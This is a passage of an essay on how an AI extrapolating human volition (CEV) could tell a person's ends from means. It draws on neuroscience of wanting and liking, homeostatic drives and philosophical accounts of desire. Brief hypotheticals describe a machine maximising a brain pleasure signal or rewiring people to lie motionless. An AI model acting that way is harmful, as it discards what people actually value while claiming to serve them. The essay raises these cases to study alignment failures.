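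Christopher Hsee and his colleagues tested something similar with means that have no other use. In their 2003 article *Medium Maximization*, a "medium" is a token, such as points or money, that people earn and then exchange for what they want. In one experiment, people could do a short task for 60 points, which would buy a serving of vanilla ice cream, or a longer task for 100 points, which would buy a serving of pistachio. Most people chose the longer task, although most said they preferred vanilla. When a similar choice involved no points, fewer people chose the longer task.

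In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and other colleagues let people earn more than they could use. For five minutes, participants could listen to pleasant music, or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise that earned them chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat the chocolates and could not take any home. Participants who earned at a high rate expected to eat 3.75 chocolates on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate less than half of them. Those who earned at a low rate put up with about as much noise. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people had worked until they were tired of it instead of stopping when they had enough, which they called "mindless accumulation".

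Points and chocolates don't seem to have become ends for these people. Someone who chose 100 points over 60 would presumably not want the points if we handed her the vanilla. She took the larger number, a rule that usually works. Someone with seven uneaten chocolates probably wishes he had listened to more music. More time to think should correct both of them, as it corrected Fred's plan for getting the banana, but it would not correct the banker, who has had decades to think about the sea.

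So when people keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful, they may have formed a habit, followed a poor rule or acquired a new end. An AI should leave habits and poor rules out of an extrapolation but include a new end, at least until it has asked whether the person wants to keep it. A brain readout could help tell the three apart if it showed what the person was representing at the time. For example, the banker may picture the open water, while the chocolate earner may only be watching a counter go up.

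### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that the brain handles wanting a thing and liking it separately. He measures liking by watching faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine no longer want food and will starve beside a dish of it, but they still lick their lips when somebody puts sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, animals with extra dopamine work harder for sugar without showing any more pleasure in it.

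In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge showed how fast wanting can change. They taught rats that when a lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that put them in a state of severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state.

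Everything these rats had experienced with the lever was bad, so a value stored as in the ice-cream example would have been negative. Their brains must have worked out the lever's new appeal from what it predicted and what their bodies now needed. An AI that had read out the rats' stored values an hour earlier would have listed the lever among the things they wanted to avoid. Some wants may not be in the brain until the occasion for them arises, although the mechanism that produces them is already there. A readout would then have to include how the brain would respond to states the person has never been in.

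Sotala leans towards using liking to distinguish ends from everything else we want. He suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that the values that matter most to us involve liking, because wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion, such as an addict's craving. This fits Alice and her vegetables quite well, but it doesn't fit the mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, since she gives up any chance of enjoying his survival. It also doesn't fit the person who would save a rodent species that they will never see.

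An AI that treated liking as the end would do worse. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) draw on work by Berridge and J. Wayne Aldridge, who describe pleasure as a "gloss" that hotspots in the brain add to a sensation, which isn't pleasant without it. A machine that maximized this gloss could apply it to every sensation, or rebuild people to feel it while lying motionless on the ground. Treating wanting as the end instead wouldn't help, because the machine could also rewire people to want only to lie there. In both cases it would preserve a brain signal but discard the things people had liked or wanted.

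### Extrapolating only the goal-directed system

Luke Muehlhauser, who headed the Singularity Institute at the time, hoped that neuroscience might make CEV easier. In *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), he follows the neuroscientist Peter Dayan in distinguishing three systems that compute values for a choice:

- The model-based system predicts what each action would lead to and evaluates the results.
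- The model-free system stores how well each action has turned out and repeats what worked.
- The Pavlovian system approaches things that are innately attractive and withdraws from things that are innately unpleasant.

Muehlhauser illustrates the second system, the model-free one, with a lever that delivers cheese. If somebody poisons the cheese, this system still favours pressing the lever, because it has stored a value for pressing but not why pressing was good. The third system can produce behaviour that defeats its purpose. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept running towards a bowl of food even though it moved away when they ran towards it and came closer when they ran away.

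Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might embrace an extrapolation of the model-based system as his own values, and reject the other two systems as approximations that take less computation. If this worked, it would separate some of the means from the ends for the AI. The stored values for the queue and the lever would be discarded, and what remained would resemble the decision-maker in the penicillin example. He added that nobody yet knew how the three systems interact, or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function.

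Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it was so convenient. He expected that if an AI kept only the coherent part, somebody would announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that evolution had selected only for what the three systems do together, so there is no reason to trust any of them alone. The planning system might overvalue some outcome, and there would have been no selection pressure to correct this if another system compensated for it. Another reader asked where the model-based system's own ends come from.

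Perhaps the most serious problem with reading a person's ends from her plans is that the final outcome in a plan may only be the point where the planning stopped. Planning takes effort, so no one plans all the way to the end of their life. In 2016, Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found evidence that people plan a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond, and that they plan fewer steps when short of time. If this is right, a student who plans as far as a good degree attaches a stored value to it, and a readout of her plan would show the degree as an end. With more time, she might plan as far as a job, and the degree would become a means. Removing the model-free system would also remove the stored values that her plans rely on.

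Muehlhauser had raised an even more basic doubt in *Do Humans Want Things?* (2011), where he questioned whether the brain assigns values to states of the world at all. He starts from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. In it, 72 per cent of participants chose a programme described as saving 200 people, but only 22 per cent chose one with the same result described as 400 people dying. He adds that neurons in two brain areas involved in choice respond to how an option compares with a reference point, not to its absolute size, which the senses discard before the signal reaches the brain.

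Readers objected that people care about things they can't sense directly. A man can care whether he has $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although no nerve connects him to the bank's computers. The objection seems right, and it limits what the finding about neurons can show. The disease experiment is harder to dismiss. An AI looking for the utility of "200 of the 600 survive" might find two different numbers, depending on how the question was worded.

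### Values as learned concepts

Sotala defines human values as concepts that group situations in which we have received rewards, so that we come to value the concepts and the situations for their own sake. Safety, for instance, would group many situations that look nothing alike but have all turned out well. He suggests that the feelings we attach to these concepts encode at least part of the brain's value function.

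He prefers this to ordinary preferences because a bare preference doesn't show the reasons behind it. American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above his land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, since otherwise every flight across the continent would have exposed the airline to countless trespass suits. An AI that had recorded only "landowners control the air above their land" could not have worked out that owners would lose little by the change.

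But Sotala's definition also makes it harder to separate ends from means. If the feelings attached to a person's concepts encode a value function, an AI that treats them as rewards completely conflates means with ends. Sotala could reply that people themselves conflate the two, and that an AI should respect this because, on his account, we really do value these concepts for their own sake. That is plausible for the banker and the sea, but not for the person who avoids invitations to the zoo, who may be glad to lose the fear.

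In their 2022 shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also start from reward but draw a different conclusion. When a baby happens to reach for a cup of juice and tastes sugar, the reward strengthens whatever in the baby's brain led it to reach, so it becomes more likely to reach when it sees juice. As the baby learns more about the world, this tendency can begin to influence its plans, such as going to the room where the juice is. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard. They think that a person's values consist of many shards, each active only in some situations, which compete and cooperate over what the person does.

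On this view, the child wants juice, not reward, even though reward taught her to want it. An AI that traced her wish back to sugar signals and supplied them directly would have misunderstood her. Shard theory also implies that people can come to want a means for its own sake if it is often part of a success. The AI would therefore find a collection of tendencies rather than a list of ends, and would have to record when each is active. A man's wish for money might be strong among his colleagues and absent on holiday, and the theory gives no reason to treat either as the true measure of how much he wants it. The theory is still largely an argument from general facts about learning, and it does little to explain which tendencies become lasting values and which remain habits like the professor's.

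Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on AI safety, goes further. He divides the brain into a part that learns during a person's lifetime (including the cortex) and a part with inborn drives (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). The learning part attaches to each thought what he calls valence, a signal of how good or bad it seems, and people tend to pursue thoughts with positive valence and drop the others. Byrnes sees no clean boundary in the brain between the wish to sit down because one's legs hurt and the wish for justice for the oppressed. Both are thoughts with positive valence, which they acquired through learning that began with inborn drives.

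If he is right, an AI cannot find a person's ends by looking for a special place or signal in the brain. If it instead counted only the inborn drives as ends, because everything else grew out of them, it would treat a woman's wish for justice as a means to something like other people's approval. It could then satisfy that wish by having people approve of her while the oppression went on. She would be right to object, because approval may explain how she came to want justice without being her purpose in wanting it.

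The readout would still give the AI something to test. The AI could convince a simulated copy of the woman that her legs no longer hurt, and her wish to sit down should disappear at once. It could also convince the copy that nobody will ever admire her for caring about justice, and see whether she still cares. She probably would for a while, but if her concern has always depended on occasional approval, it might fade over the years, as the value of the van's tune fades over many visits without ice cream. The AI would then get one answer after a day and another after ten years, and neither the working definition nor the readout specifies how long it should wait.

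## Would hunger, lust, fear and anger survive extrapolation?

Hunger, lust, fear and anger are primitive drives, the inborn motives from which Byrnes thinks our other wishes grew. Each has a biological function. Hunger gets animals to eat, lust gets them to mate, fear keeps them out of danger, and anger discourages others from mistreating them. An AI that mistook these functions for people's own purposes would classify all four drives as means, and could discard them once it had better ways to keep people nourished, reproducing and safe.

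### Evolution's means can be a person's ends

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why the function of a drive doesn't settle what a person values. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it has no mind or goals. An animal that tried directly to maximise copies of its genes would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they threatened its survival. Even without hunger, it would eat once it knew that it needed food to reproduce.

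No animal evolved to value only reproduction and reason its way to everything else, partly because early brains could not have followed the reasoning. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which gets the animal through the winter, and it can then mate in spring and have young in summer. An animal that likes the taste of apples doesn't need to know any of this. Brains evolved to find certain things rewarding because those things had usually led to offspring. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Rebuilding the brain around reproduction would have been a much bigger change.

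Evolution produced many separate desires, each of which operates whether or not it serves its original function. Sex can be pleasurable when it can't produce a child, and dying people still ask for water when drinking it won't save them.

The man with the sick sister wants to give her penicillin because he believes it will save her, so a fact about the drug can change his mind. But people rarely want dessert because they believe it will give them more descendants, so learning that it won't doesn't change their reason for wanting it. The "knew more" clause therefore doesn't remove a desire just because the person learns how it evolved.

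*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) quotes the economist Robin Hanson describing a very different attitude. Someone could see himself mainly as a product of natural selection, make continued success at it his core value, and reject everything else about himself as random error. Having descendants would then be an end for him because he had adopted it as one, and an AI could not assume that other people had done the same.

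The same post asks whether sex is a terminal goal or one that depends on certain hormones and sensory organs, and answers that this varies with context. But depending on a hormone doesn't make a desire instrumental. A mother's love for her son also depends on the state of her brain, but she doesn't love him for the sake of that state. The working definition depends on what a person expects to get from a thing, whereas hormones are part of what causes them to want it.

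Learning about a drive's origin can still matter when the drive comes with a belief. Anger usually includes the belief that somebody has done wrong, and fear the belief that something is dangerous. A jealous man who learns why jealousy evolved may stop taking his anger as evidence that his wife has deceived him. Knowledge can therefore correct fear and anger in a way it can't correct hunger, which includes no such belief.

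### What would be left of hunger?

Suppose an AI has altered Nora's body so that it never needs food. Her wish to eat had several parts, and the alteration affects them differently.

Nora wanted nourishment only to stay alive and well, so she no longer has any use for it. She also ate to relieve the discomfort of hunger, but relief is only worth having for someone who is uncomfortable, so if she never feels hungry, she loses nothing by going without it.

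Nora may still want the pleasure of eating. A ripe peach tastes good even to people who are full, and she might want one even though her body can do without the nutrients. If she wants the peach itself, the AI could not satisfy her by giving some other sensation the "pleasure gloss" that Muehlhauser and Helm describe. But some of the pleasure may depend on appetite, since food usually tastes better to hungry people. If peaches became dull, she might ask for an appetite before dinner. She would want it as a means of enjoying her food, and would have no reason to want the hunger of someone who can't get a meal.

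Nora also used to eat with her family every evening. She could hear about their day on a walk instead, but she might still miss the dinners, which were part of family life just as Thursday evening was part of the holiday in Lisbon. For a Muslim who fasts during Ramadan, hunger itself can be part of something valuable. If he never felt hungry, the fast would be effortless, and he might feel that it had lost much of its point.

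If an AI recorded Nora's wish to eat only as an end, it would keep feeding her for no reason, but if it recorded it only as a means, it would take away her peaches and family dinners.

### Hunger as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical model of drives like hunger and thirst. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as its temperature and glucose level, each with a set point that the body tries to maintain. The drive D is the distance between the body's current state and its set points. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

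reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the state of the body beforehand, and K is the change that the outcome makes to it.

Suppose Fred is 40 units short of water and needs nothing else. A drink that supplies 40 units reduces his drive from 40 to 0, so its reward is 40. If he is also 30 units short of food, his drive (measured as a straight-line distance) is √(40² + 30²) = 50. The same drink reduces it to 30, so hunger has halved the drink's reward to 20. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with the observation that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

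An AI measuring how strong Fred's wishes are will get different answers before and after he eats, and neither answer is more truly his. It would have to record how his wishes vary with the state of his body, or let him choose the state in which he would like to be consulted.

In this model, food is worth nothing to Nora because her body is always at its set point. Making her hungry so that she could enjoy being fed would also be pointless. Becoming 50 units hungry has a reward of −50, and a meal that removes the hunger has a reward of 50, so the total is zero. This is potential-based shaping again, in which a program gains nothing by returning to the state it started in. If later rewards count for less, the total is slightly negative. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one step between the hunger and the meal, it is −50 + 0.9 × 50 = −5.

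Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when the future is discounted, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises the body's discounted deviation from its set points. If people got nothing from food beyond staying at those set points, an AI could keep them there with an intravenous drip, and they would have no reason to object.

But experiments suggest that food in the mouth matters too. In one that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals had learned to work a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected it and introduced a yellow key. Animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it. Others got the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and they never learned to use the key. Yet water from the tube did quench their thirst, because animals that received water by both routes stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

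Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates what food and drink will do for the body from their taste and smell, without waiting for digestion. On this account, water that bypasses the mouth isn't tasted, so the brain estimates its effect as zero. Animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate its effect.

For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward, regardless of what the body needs. Suppose Fred is full, and a dessert would take him 10 units past his set point. Its reward is −10 + T, so if T is 15, the reward is 5 and he eats it. Simulated agents with access to such food ate more than agents with ordinary food and settled above their set points.

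Keramati and Gutkin treat this as irrational, and it is if the aim is a stable body, but Fred may have other aims. People who know that saccharin contains no calories still put it in their coffee. If they liked it only because they thought it was nourishing, they should stop liking it when they learn the truth, just as Fred stopped wanting box A when he learned where the diamond was. Someone who knows the facts about saccharin isn't mistaken about its calories, even if his brain misjudges them, so an extrapolation should keep his taste for sweetness unless he has some reason to reject it.

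### Desires that people would rather not have

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants it not to determine what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university teaching notes, if the craving stopped moving him to take the drug, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back.

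Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires second-order desires, and thought that having a particular kind of them makes someone a person. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, observes that neither the unwilling nor the willing addict controls his action, but that they differ in whether the action expresses his self. An AI that only watched them take the drug could miss this difference.

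Both addicts may want the drug for its own sake, so the distinction between ends and means does not explain how they differ. But the unwilling addict has a second-order desire to be free of that end, and the clause "were more the people we wished we were" gives the AI a reason to leave it out. A drive therefore survives only if it is not merely a means the person no longer needs, and the person does not want to be rid of it.

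Frankfurt also imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it. Similarly, a woman might want to feel angry about injustice without wanting it to make her hurt anybody. An AI could then leave her the feeling and weaken its effect on her actions. If it removed her anger altogether, it might also remove part of how she cares about the victims.

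Yudkowsky applies a similar test to Fred's hatred of Steve. The AI finds that Fred's stated reason for the murder is a rationalization, and that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that no such beings exist. If his hatred diminished, he would reject the plan and be horrified at the man he used to be. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition, though he counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would see this regret much like Fred's regret over choosing the wrong box.

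Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", which is what we are, from the "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were. An extrapolation should include the wish to be humane along with our existing drives. That would not mean removing anger and lust from everyone, since many people don't want to lose them.

The main difficulty is that people can be wrong about which desires they ought to have. A gay man who grew up in a strict community may wish that he weren't attracted to men. Someone with anorexia may want never to feel hungry again. If an AI simply obeyed these second-order desires, it would remove the man's attraction to men and make it easier for the person with anorexia to starve. A third-order desire might correct the mistake, but people can be wrong at that level too.

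One remedy is to check whether a second-order desire is terminal or instrumental, as we would with any other desire. The gay man may want to lose his attraction only because he expects his family to reject him or God to punish him. If he would be happy with his attraction without those threats, his wish to change is instrumental, and the AI should not act on it. This test won't catch every mistake, because he may have absorbed the shame so thoroughly that he now wants to be straight for its own sake. It also doesn't rule out cruelty in a man who enjoys it and approves of it.

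Other people have no opinion about their drives. Frankfurt's third addict, the "wanton", never considers whether he wants his craving, and Frankfurt also classed young children and all non-human animals as wantons. Most adults are probably a little like this about hunger. They have never had the option of doing without it, so the AI would have to predict what they would think if they had that option.

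### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", whether or not the person approves of the desire. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises them, blames them or tells them what to want.

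Brandt expected this to weaken desires that came from false beliefs or untypical experiences, and those that early deprivation had exaggerated. Suppose a man went hungry as a child and still hoards food. Under Brandt's procedure, the man would picture the full shops and his steady income every time he felt the urge to buy more tins. Brandt would consider the urge irrational if it faded, but would have no objection to it if it never did.

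The repetition makes this stronger than telling someone a fact once. People who fear flying often already know the accident statistics. An AI that told them the facts once and then treated any remaining fear as a terminal value would have stopped extrapolating too early.

Ordinary hunger would probably survive Brandt's test, since it doesn't come from a false belief or a strange childhood. The unwilling addict's craving might too. If he pictured the damage every time he reached for the drug and still wanted it, Brandt would have to call his craving rational, even though he hates it. Frankfurt's test gives a better answer in the addict's case.

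Brandt's test can also eliminate desires that seem worth keeping. A new nurse may very much want to comfort her patients, but after years of seeing pain every day, she may want to comfort them less, even though she hasn't learned that their pain matters less than she thought. Likewise, a man who vividly pictured digestion at every meal might stop wanting to dine with his friends, though he would have learned no reason not to.

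The AI would therefore need to know why a desire faded. The procedure removed the hoarder's false expectation of a shortage. The nurse had made no mistake, and repetition only dulled her response. But to tell such cases apart, the AI has to judge which facts are reasons to give up a desire, and Brandt had hoped to avoid such judgments.

### People whose drives have changed

An AI could also use real cases as well as imagined ones, because medicine and illness have already changed these drives in many people. Drugs such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) reduce appetite by imitating the gut hormone GLP-1. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. When participants could eat as much as they liked, they ate about 24 per cent less on the drug. They also felt less hungry, had fewer cravings and were less attracted to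 fatty food.

Many users of GLP-1 drugs say they are glad to be rid of "food noise", or constant, unwanted thoughts about eating. Others complain that they no longer look forward to meals. We would expect roughly this if the urge to eat and the pleasure of eating are separate parts of hunger, and if people mostly want to keep the pleasure. But it is weak evidence about any one person, because the drugs can reduce both and can also cause nausea.

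Many people also stop taking these drugs. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined the health records of about 125,000 American adults who had started one. Within a year, 65 per cent of those without type 2 diabetes and 47 per cent of those with it had stopped. The drugs are expensive and have unpleasant side effects, so we can't infer that these people wanted their hunger back.

Even a satisfied user of appetite-suppressing drugs may not want less appetite for its own sake. Most people take the drugs to lose weight or protect their health. If an AI could keep them slim and healthy however much they ate, some would ask for their old appetite back, like the Fred who wanted to lose his sweet tooth only to save his teeth. Others would still be glad to think about food less. Telling the two groups apart would require removing the health problem and asking again, which no trial of these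 drugs can yet do.

Hormone treatment provides similar evidence about lust. Katrien Wierckx and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 200 trans women after hormone treatment and surgery. About 62 per cent said their sexual desire had fallen, and 73 per cent rarely or never felt any. Of those 73 per cent, only about a third said this distressed them or caused trouble in a relationship. Most of the others apparently didn't miss it much, although they had also gained a body they wanted, which may have made up for the loss.

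Men who chose castration gave more divided answers. In a 2007 survey of 92 such men by Michelle Brett and colleagues, about half said they most appreciated their new control over their sexual urges, but nearly two thirds listed loss of libido as a major side effect. A man can be glad that lust no longer distracts him and still miss wanting his partner. Because these men sought out castration, we can learn little from them about how most people would feel.

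The best-known case of lost fear is S.M., a woman whose amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, was destroyed by a rare disease. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to a haunted house, where she laughed and led the way. At a pet shop, she held a snake and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones, although she had always said she hated snakes. She had also been held up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and the researchers suspected she was slow to recognise danger.

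S.M. had lost protection she still needed. If an AI kept people safe, they would no longer need fear for protection, and most would probably be glad to live without dread. They might keep a little fear for horror films and roller coasters. Some might also want to be able to fear for others, because a father who felt calm while his daughter was missing could worry that he had stopped loving her.

None of these researchers was studying extrapolation, so applying their results to it is an inference. The inference is risky because people who have lost a drive judge the loss without it, and most people will not miss a desire they no longer feel. If somebody drugged a man until he stopped loving his daughter, he might not mind that either. So an AI's prediction that Fred would not regret losing his hatred is, by itself, poor evidence that he should lose it.

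The case against Fred's hatred is stronger because he wanted to be free of it while he still felt it. An AI could make this a general requirement and remove a drive only if the person, when well informed, wants to lose it beforehand and would not want it back afterward. Many people's food noise would probably meet this condition, as would Fred's wish to kill Steve. A man's sexual desire would not meet it if he values that desire now, even if he would be content without it later.

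## What would happen to tastes and attachments peculiar to one person?

Everyone gets hungry, but some of Fred's tastes and attachments are unusual or unique to him. Only he loves his dog, only he is writing a history of the town's bus shelters, and he may be the only person in his street who likes anchovies on pizza. CEV has an AI act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but wishes like Fred's would not drop out at the start, because agreement matters only when the AI combines people's wishes, after it has worked out what each person wants.

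Arbital uses pizza toppings to explain how to combine different people's volitions. Nearly all humans might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, however much they learned, but they might never agree on the best topping. The AI should therefore protect people from becoming paperclips and let them choose their own pizza. One person's taste for anchovies is no reason for the AI to act on humanity's behalf, or to stop that person from eating them.

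Even when many people's volitions are combined, a rare wish can have a large effect if it is strong enough. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted. According to Arbital's entry, a small group who strongly objected could therefore be enough to protect the animals.

Extrapolating one person's volition doesn't remove a wish just because it is rare. The AI doesn't need to compare Fred with his neighbours to find out what he would want on reflection. If it dropped unusual wishes at this point, it would lose some that matter later. For example, in a country of meat-eaters, it would discard an animal-rights activist's objection to eating meat before weighing it.

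### One person's mind or the human mind?

Some people instead read CEV as extrapolating what human minds have in common and ignoring what is peculiar to any one mind. Readers argued about this in the LessWrong comments on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026). One commenter wanted the AI to identify the procedure by which human beings in general make decisions, and to extrapolate that. Individuals would fill in this common template differently, much as children with the same ability to learn language learn different languages. The result would be too abstract to include an instruction to fix toothaches, which would follow from a broader principle and the facts about toothaches.

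Another commenter objected that CEV is meant to depend on everything about each particular person, including how they want the AI to extrapolate them. Extrapolating the ancient Greeks might then give a different result from extrapolating us, because the Greeks might still want glorious deaths in battle after reflection.

The 2004 essay supports the objection, because Yudkowsky explains extrapolation through Fred's hatred of Steve and Fred's hope of becoming a being of pure energy, neither of which is part of human nature. But the choice between the two readings may matter less if the template is abstract. Human nature includes a tendency to get attached to particular people, places and pursuits, even if it doesn't include a love of bus shelters. An AI that started from this tendency would still have to look at Fred to find out what he is attached to. If the template listed only things that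 most people enjoy, such as company and music, the AI would give Fred a life that suits most people but leaves out his own attachments.

### Tastes

Fred likes anchovies for their own sake, so new facts have little to correct. But they can show that what he took for one taste is two. In an example from the same discussion, a man values the feeling of heat in his mouth and doesn't know that it can come from either temperature or spices. Once he knows, he could value hot food, spicy food, both or neither. The commenter thinks the choice belongs to the man. The man might ask which he would have come to value if he had known the difference from the start, or he might want the AI to run several extrapolations and give each some weight.

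A reader of another LessWrong post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), made the bolder claim that tastes rest on hidden beliefs. On this view, a dish becomes disgusting after food poisoning because the person has learned that it doesn't provide what they really wanted. This doesn't fit every case. The psychologist Martin Seligman once fell ill after eating steak with sauce béarnaise. He found out that stomach flu, not the sauce, had made him ill, yet he still found the sauce disgusting. If his disgust had rested only on a mistaken belief, learning the facts should have ended it. An AI might still leave the disgust out of his extrapolation if he wanted to enjoy the sauce again.

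An AI should also be careful about adding tastes. Many people dislike beer or blue cheese at first and learn to enjoy them. Someone who learns to like beer will be glad he did, but he wouldn't have missed it otherwise. Which outcome he gets depends on the path he takes. One participant in the discussion pointed out that people who could edit their own minds might give themselves a passion for triangles, fill a palace with pictures of them and be delighted. Their delight would not show that they had wanted triangles all along.

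### Counting blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose with full information and careful thought, so he accepted that counting grass is good for this man.

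Rawls would look for other explanations first. Perhaps the man learned to dread company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. Counting would then be a means, and he might lose interest in it if he had a quiet house where nobody visited. If he still went out to count every morning, counting would be at least partly an end for him. The AI could also tell him how many blades there are, which would satisfy him if he wanted only the number but would probably annoy him if he wanted to count them himself.

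When a wish is odd, the AI has good reason to check for a hidden purpose or a false belief behind it, because few people arrive at such a wish in the usual ways. But if the AI finds neither, and the wish would survive the repeated reminders in Brandt's test, the AI can't treat the oddness itself as a defect.

A more respectable project that many people share may be less likely to survive extrapolation than the grass counter's if, unlike his, it depends on a false belief. For centuries, people tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Thomas Hobbes believed he had done it, but in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible. A man who has spent thirty years on the problem should give it up when he understands the proof, unless he enjoys drawing the figures anyway.

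### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described a stranger preference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about the pains and pleasures in every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows he will be the one in pain and it will hurt as much as it would on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even though the man has his facts right.

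*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's defense of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If his preferences change at midnight, he will regret having scheduled a painful operation for Tuesday. On Monday he makes sure that he will suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he would do anything to stop it. An AI can't satisfy both wishes. Yudkowsky would call this conflict muddle, and the AI would have to work out whether the man would want to keep his indifference if he thought about the whole week at once.

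Suppose instead that pain doesn't bother him on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Then he has no regrets, and his preference looks more like the grass counter's. Parfit might still call it irrational, because a day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. But Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require a person to have good reasons for what he wants. The AI could hold the man to Parfit's standard only if the man accepted it, or would after more thought.

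Arbital's entry has a more ordinary example of conflicting preferences. A man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these choices, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. An AI could still help him in several ways. It could find out which topping he picks when he sees all three, or which he enjoys most. It could tell him that his preferences go in a circle and ask again, though his answer might depend on how it explained the problem. Or it could make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous and let him choose. If he is a vegetarian, serving him pepperoni would not help him, even if he would like the taste best.

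### Preferences with a suspect history

Other preferences seem ordinary until we learn where they came from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined "adaptive preferences", which people form when they unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. He took his title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Tasting the grapes would correct the fox's false belief. But a woman whose village never let girls go to school may know what schools offer and sincerely not want it.

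Elster contrasted such preferences with those that people learn from experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the city will usually still prefer it after moving back to the country. An adaptive preference is more likely to reverse when the options change. An AI could therefore open the school to a simulated copy of the woman and give the copy time to get used to the idea. If the copy then wanted to study, the AI should not treat the woman's earlier indifference as one of her ends. The indifference spared her some frustration, but she didn't adopt it for that purpose, so it wasn't a means in the usual sense either.

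Some preferences that began as adaptations should be kept. Suppose a pianist injures her hand and takes up conducting because she can no longer play. If an AI healed her hand, she might return to the piano, or she might find that she now loves conducting more. If she does love conducting more, that love no longer depends on the injury, and an AI that discounted it because of its origin would take away something she wants.

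Nearly every attachment began partly by accident. If a man had gone to a different university, he would probably have married somebody else and loved her just as much. That accident explains how he came to love his wife, but it doesn't make her a means to something else, because the working definition doesn't depend on how a want began.

Accidents like this are more troubling when they produce beliefs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a disputed distinction between two kinds of truth that was popular at Oxford, where he had studied. He thought he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard instead. This bothered him, because whether the distinction is sound doesn't depend on where he went to university. A husband who learns that he might have loved someone else has less reason to be bothered. He hasn't discovered a mistake, since he never thought that every reasonable man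 ought to love his wife. But if he fell in love because of a lie she told him, the truth might well change his feelings.

### Why a better substitute may not do

In a late essay, *Rescuing Conservatism*, Cohen described an eraser he had used since he became a lecturer. It had once been a clean cube and was now dingy and misshapen. He would have hated to lose it, even if he could have replaced it with one of exactly the same shape and colour. The replacement would have done everything the old eraser did, so by the working definition the old one was partly an end for him.

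Cohen called this personal value, because it came from his own history with the eraser. He thought people can also value a thing as the particular thing it is without any such history. Someone who cares about a fine old building doesn't want a developer to demolish it and build a slightly finer one. If people cared only about the total value in the world, they would welcome every such exchange.

Suppose a family's house is worth 10 to them for its comfort and location, and an AI could replace it with one worth 12. An AI that counted only these features would replace the house, expecting a gain of 2. But if the family also values keeping this particular house at 5, the replacement would leave them 3 worse off, and they should refuse any new house worth less than 15. Cohen did not think that existing things should always be kept, and a good enough replacement can make up for the loss.

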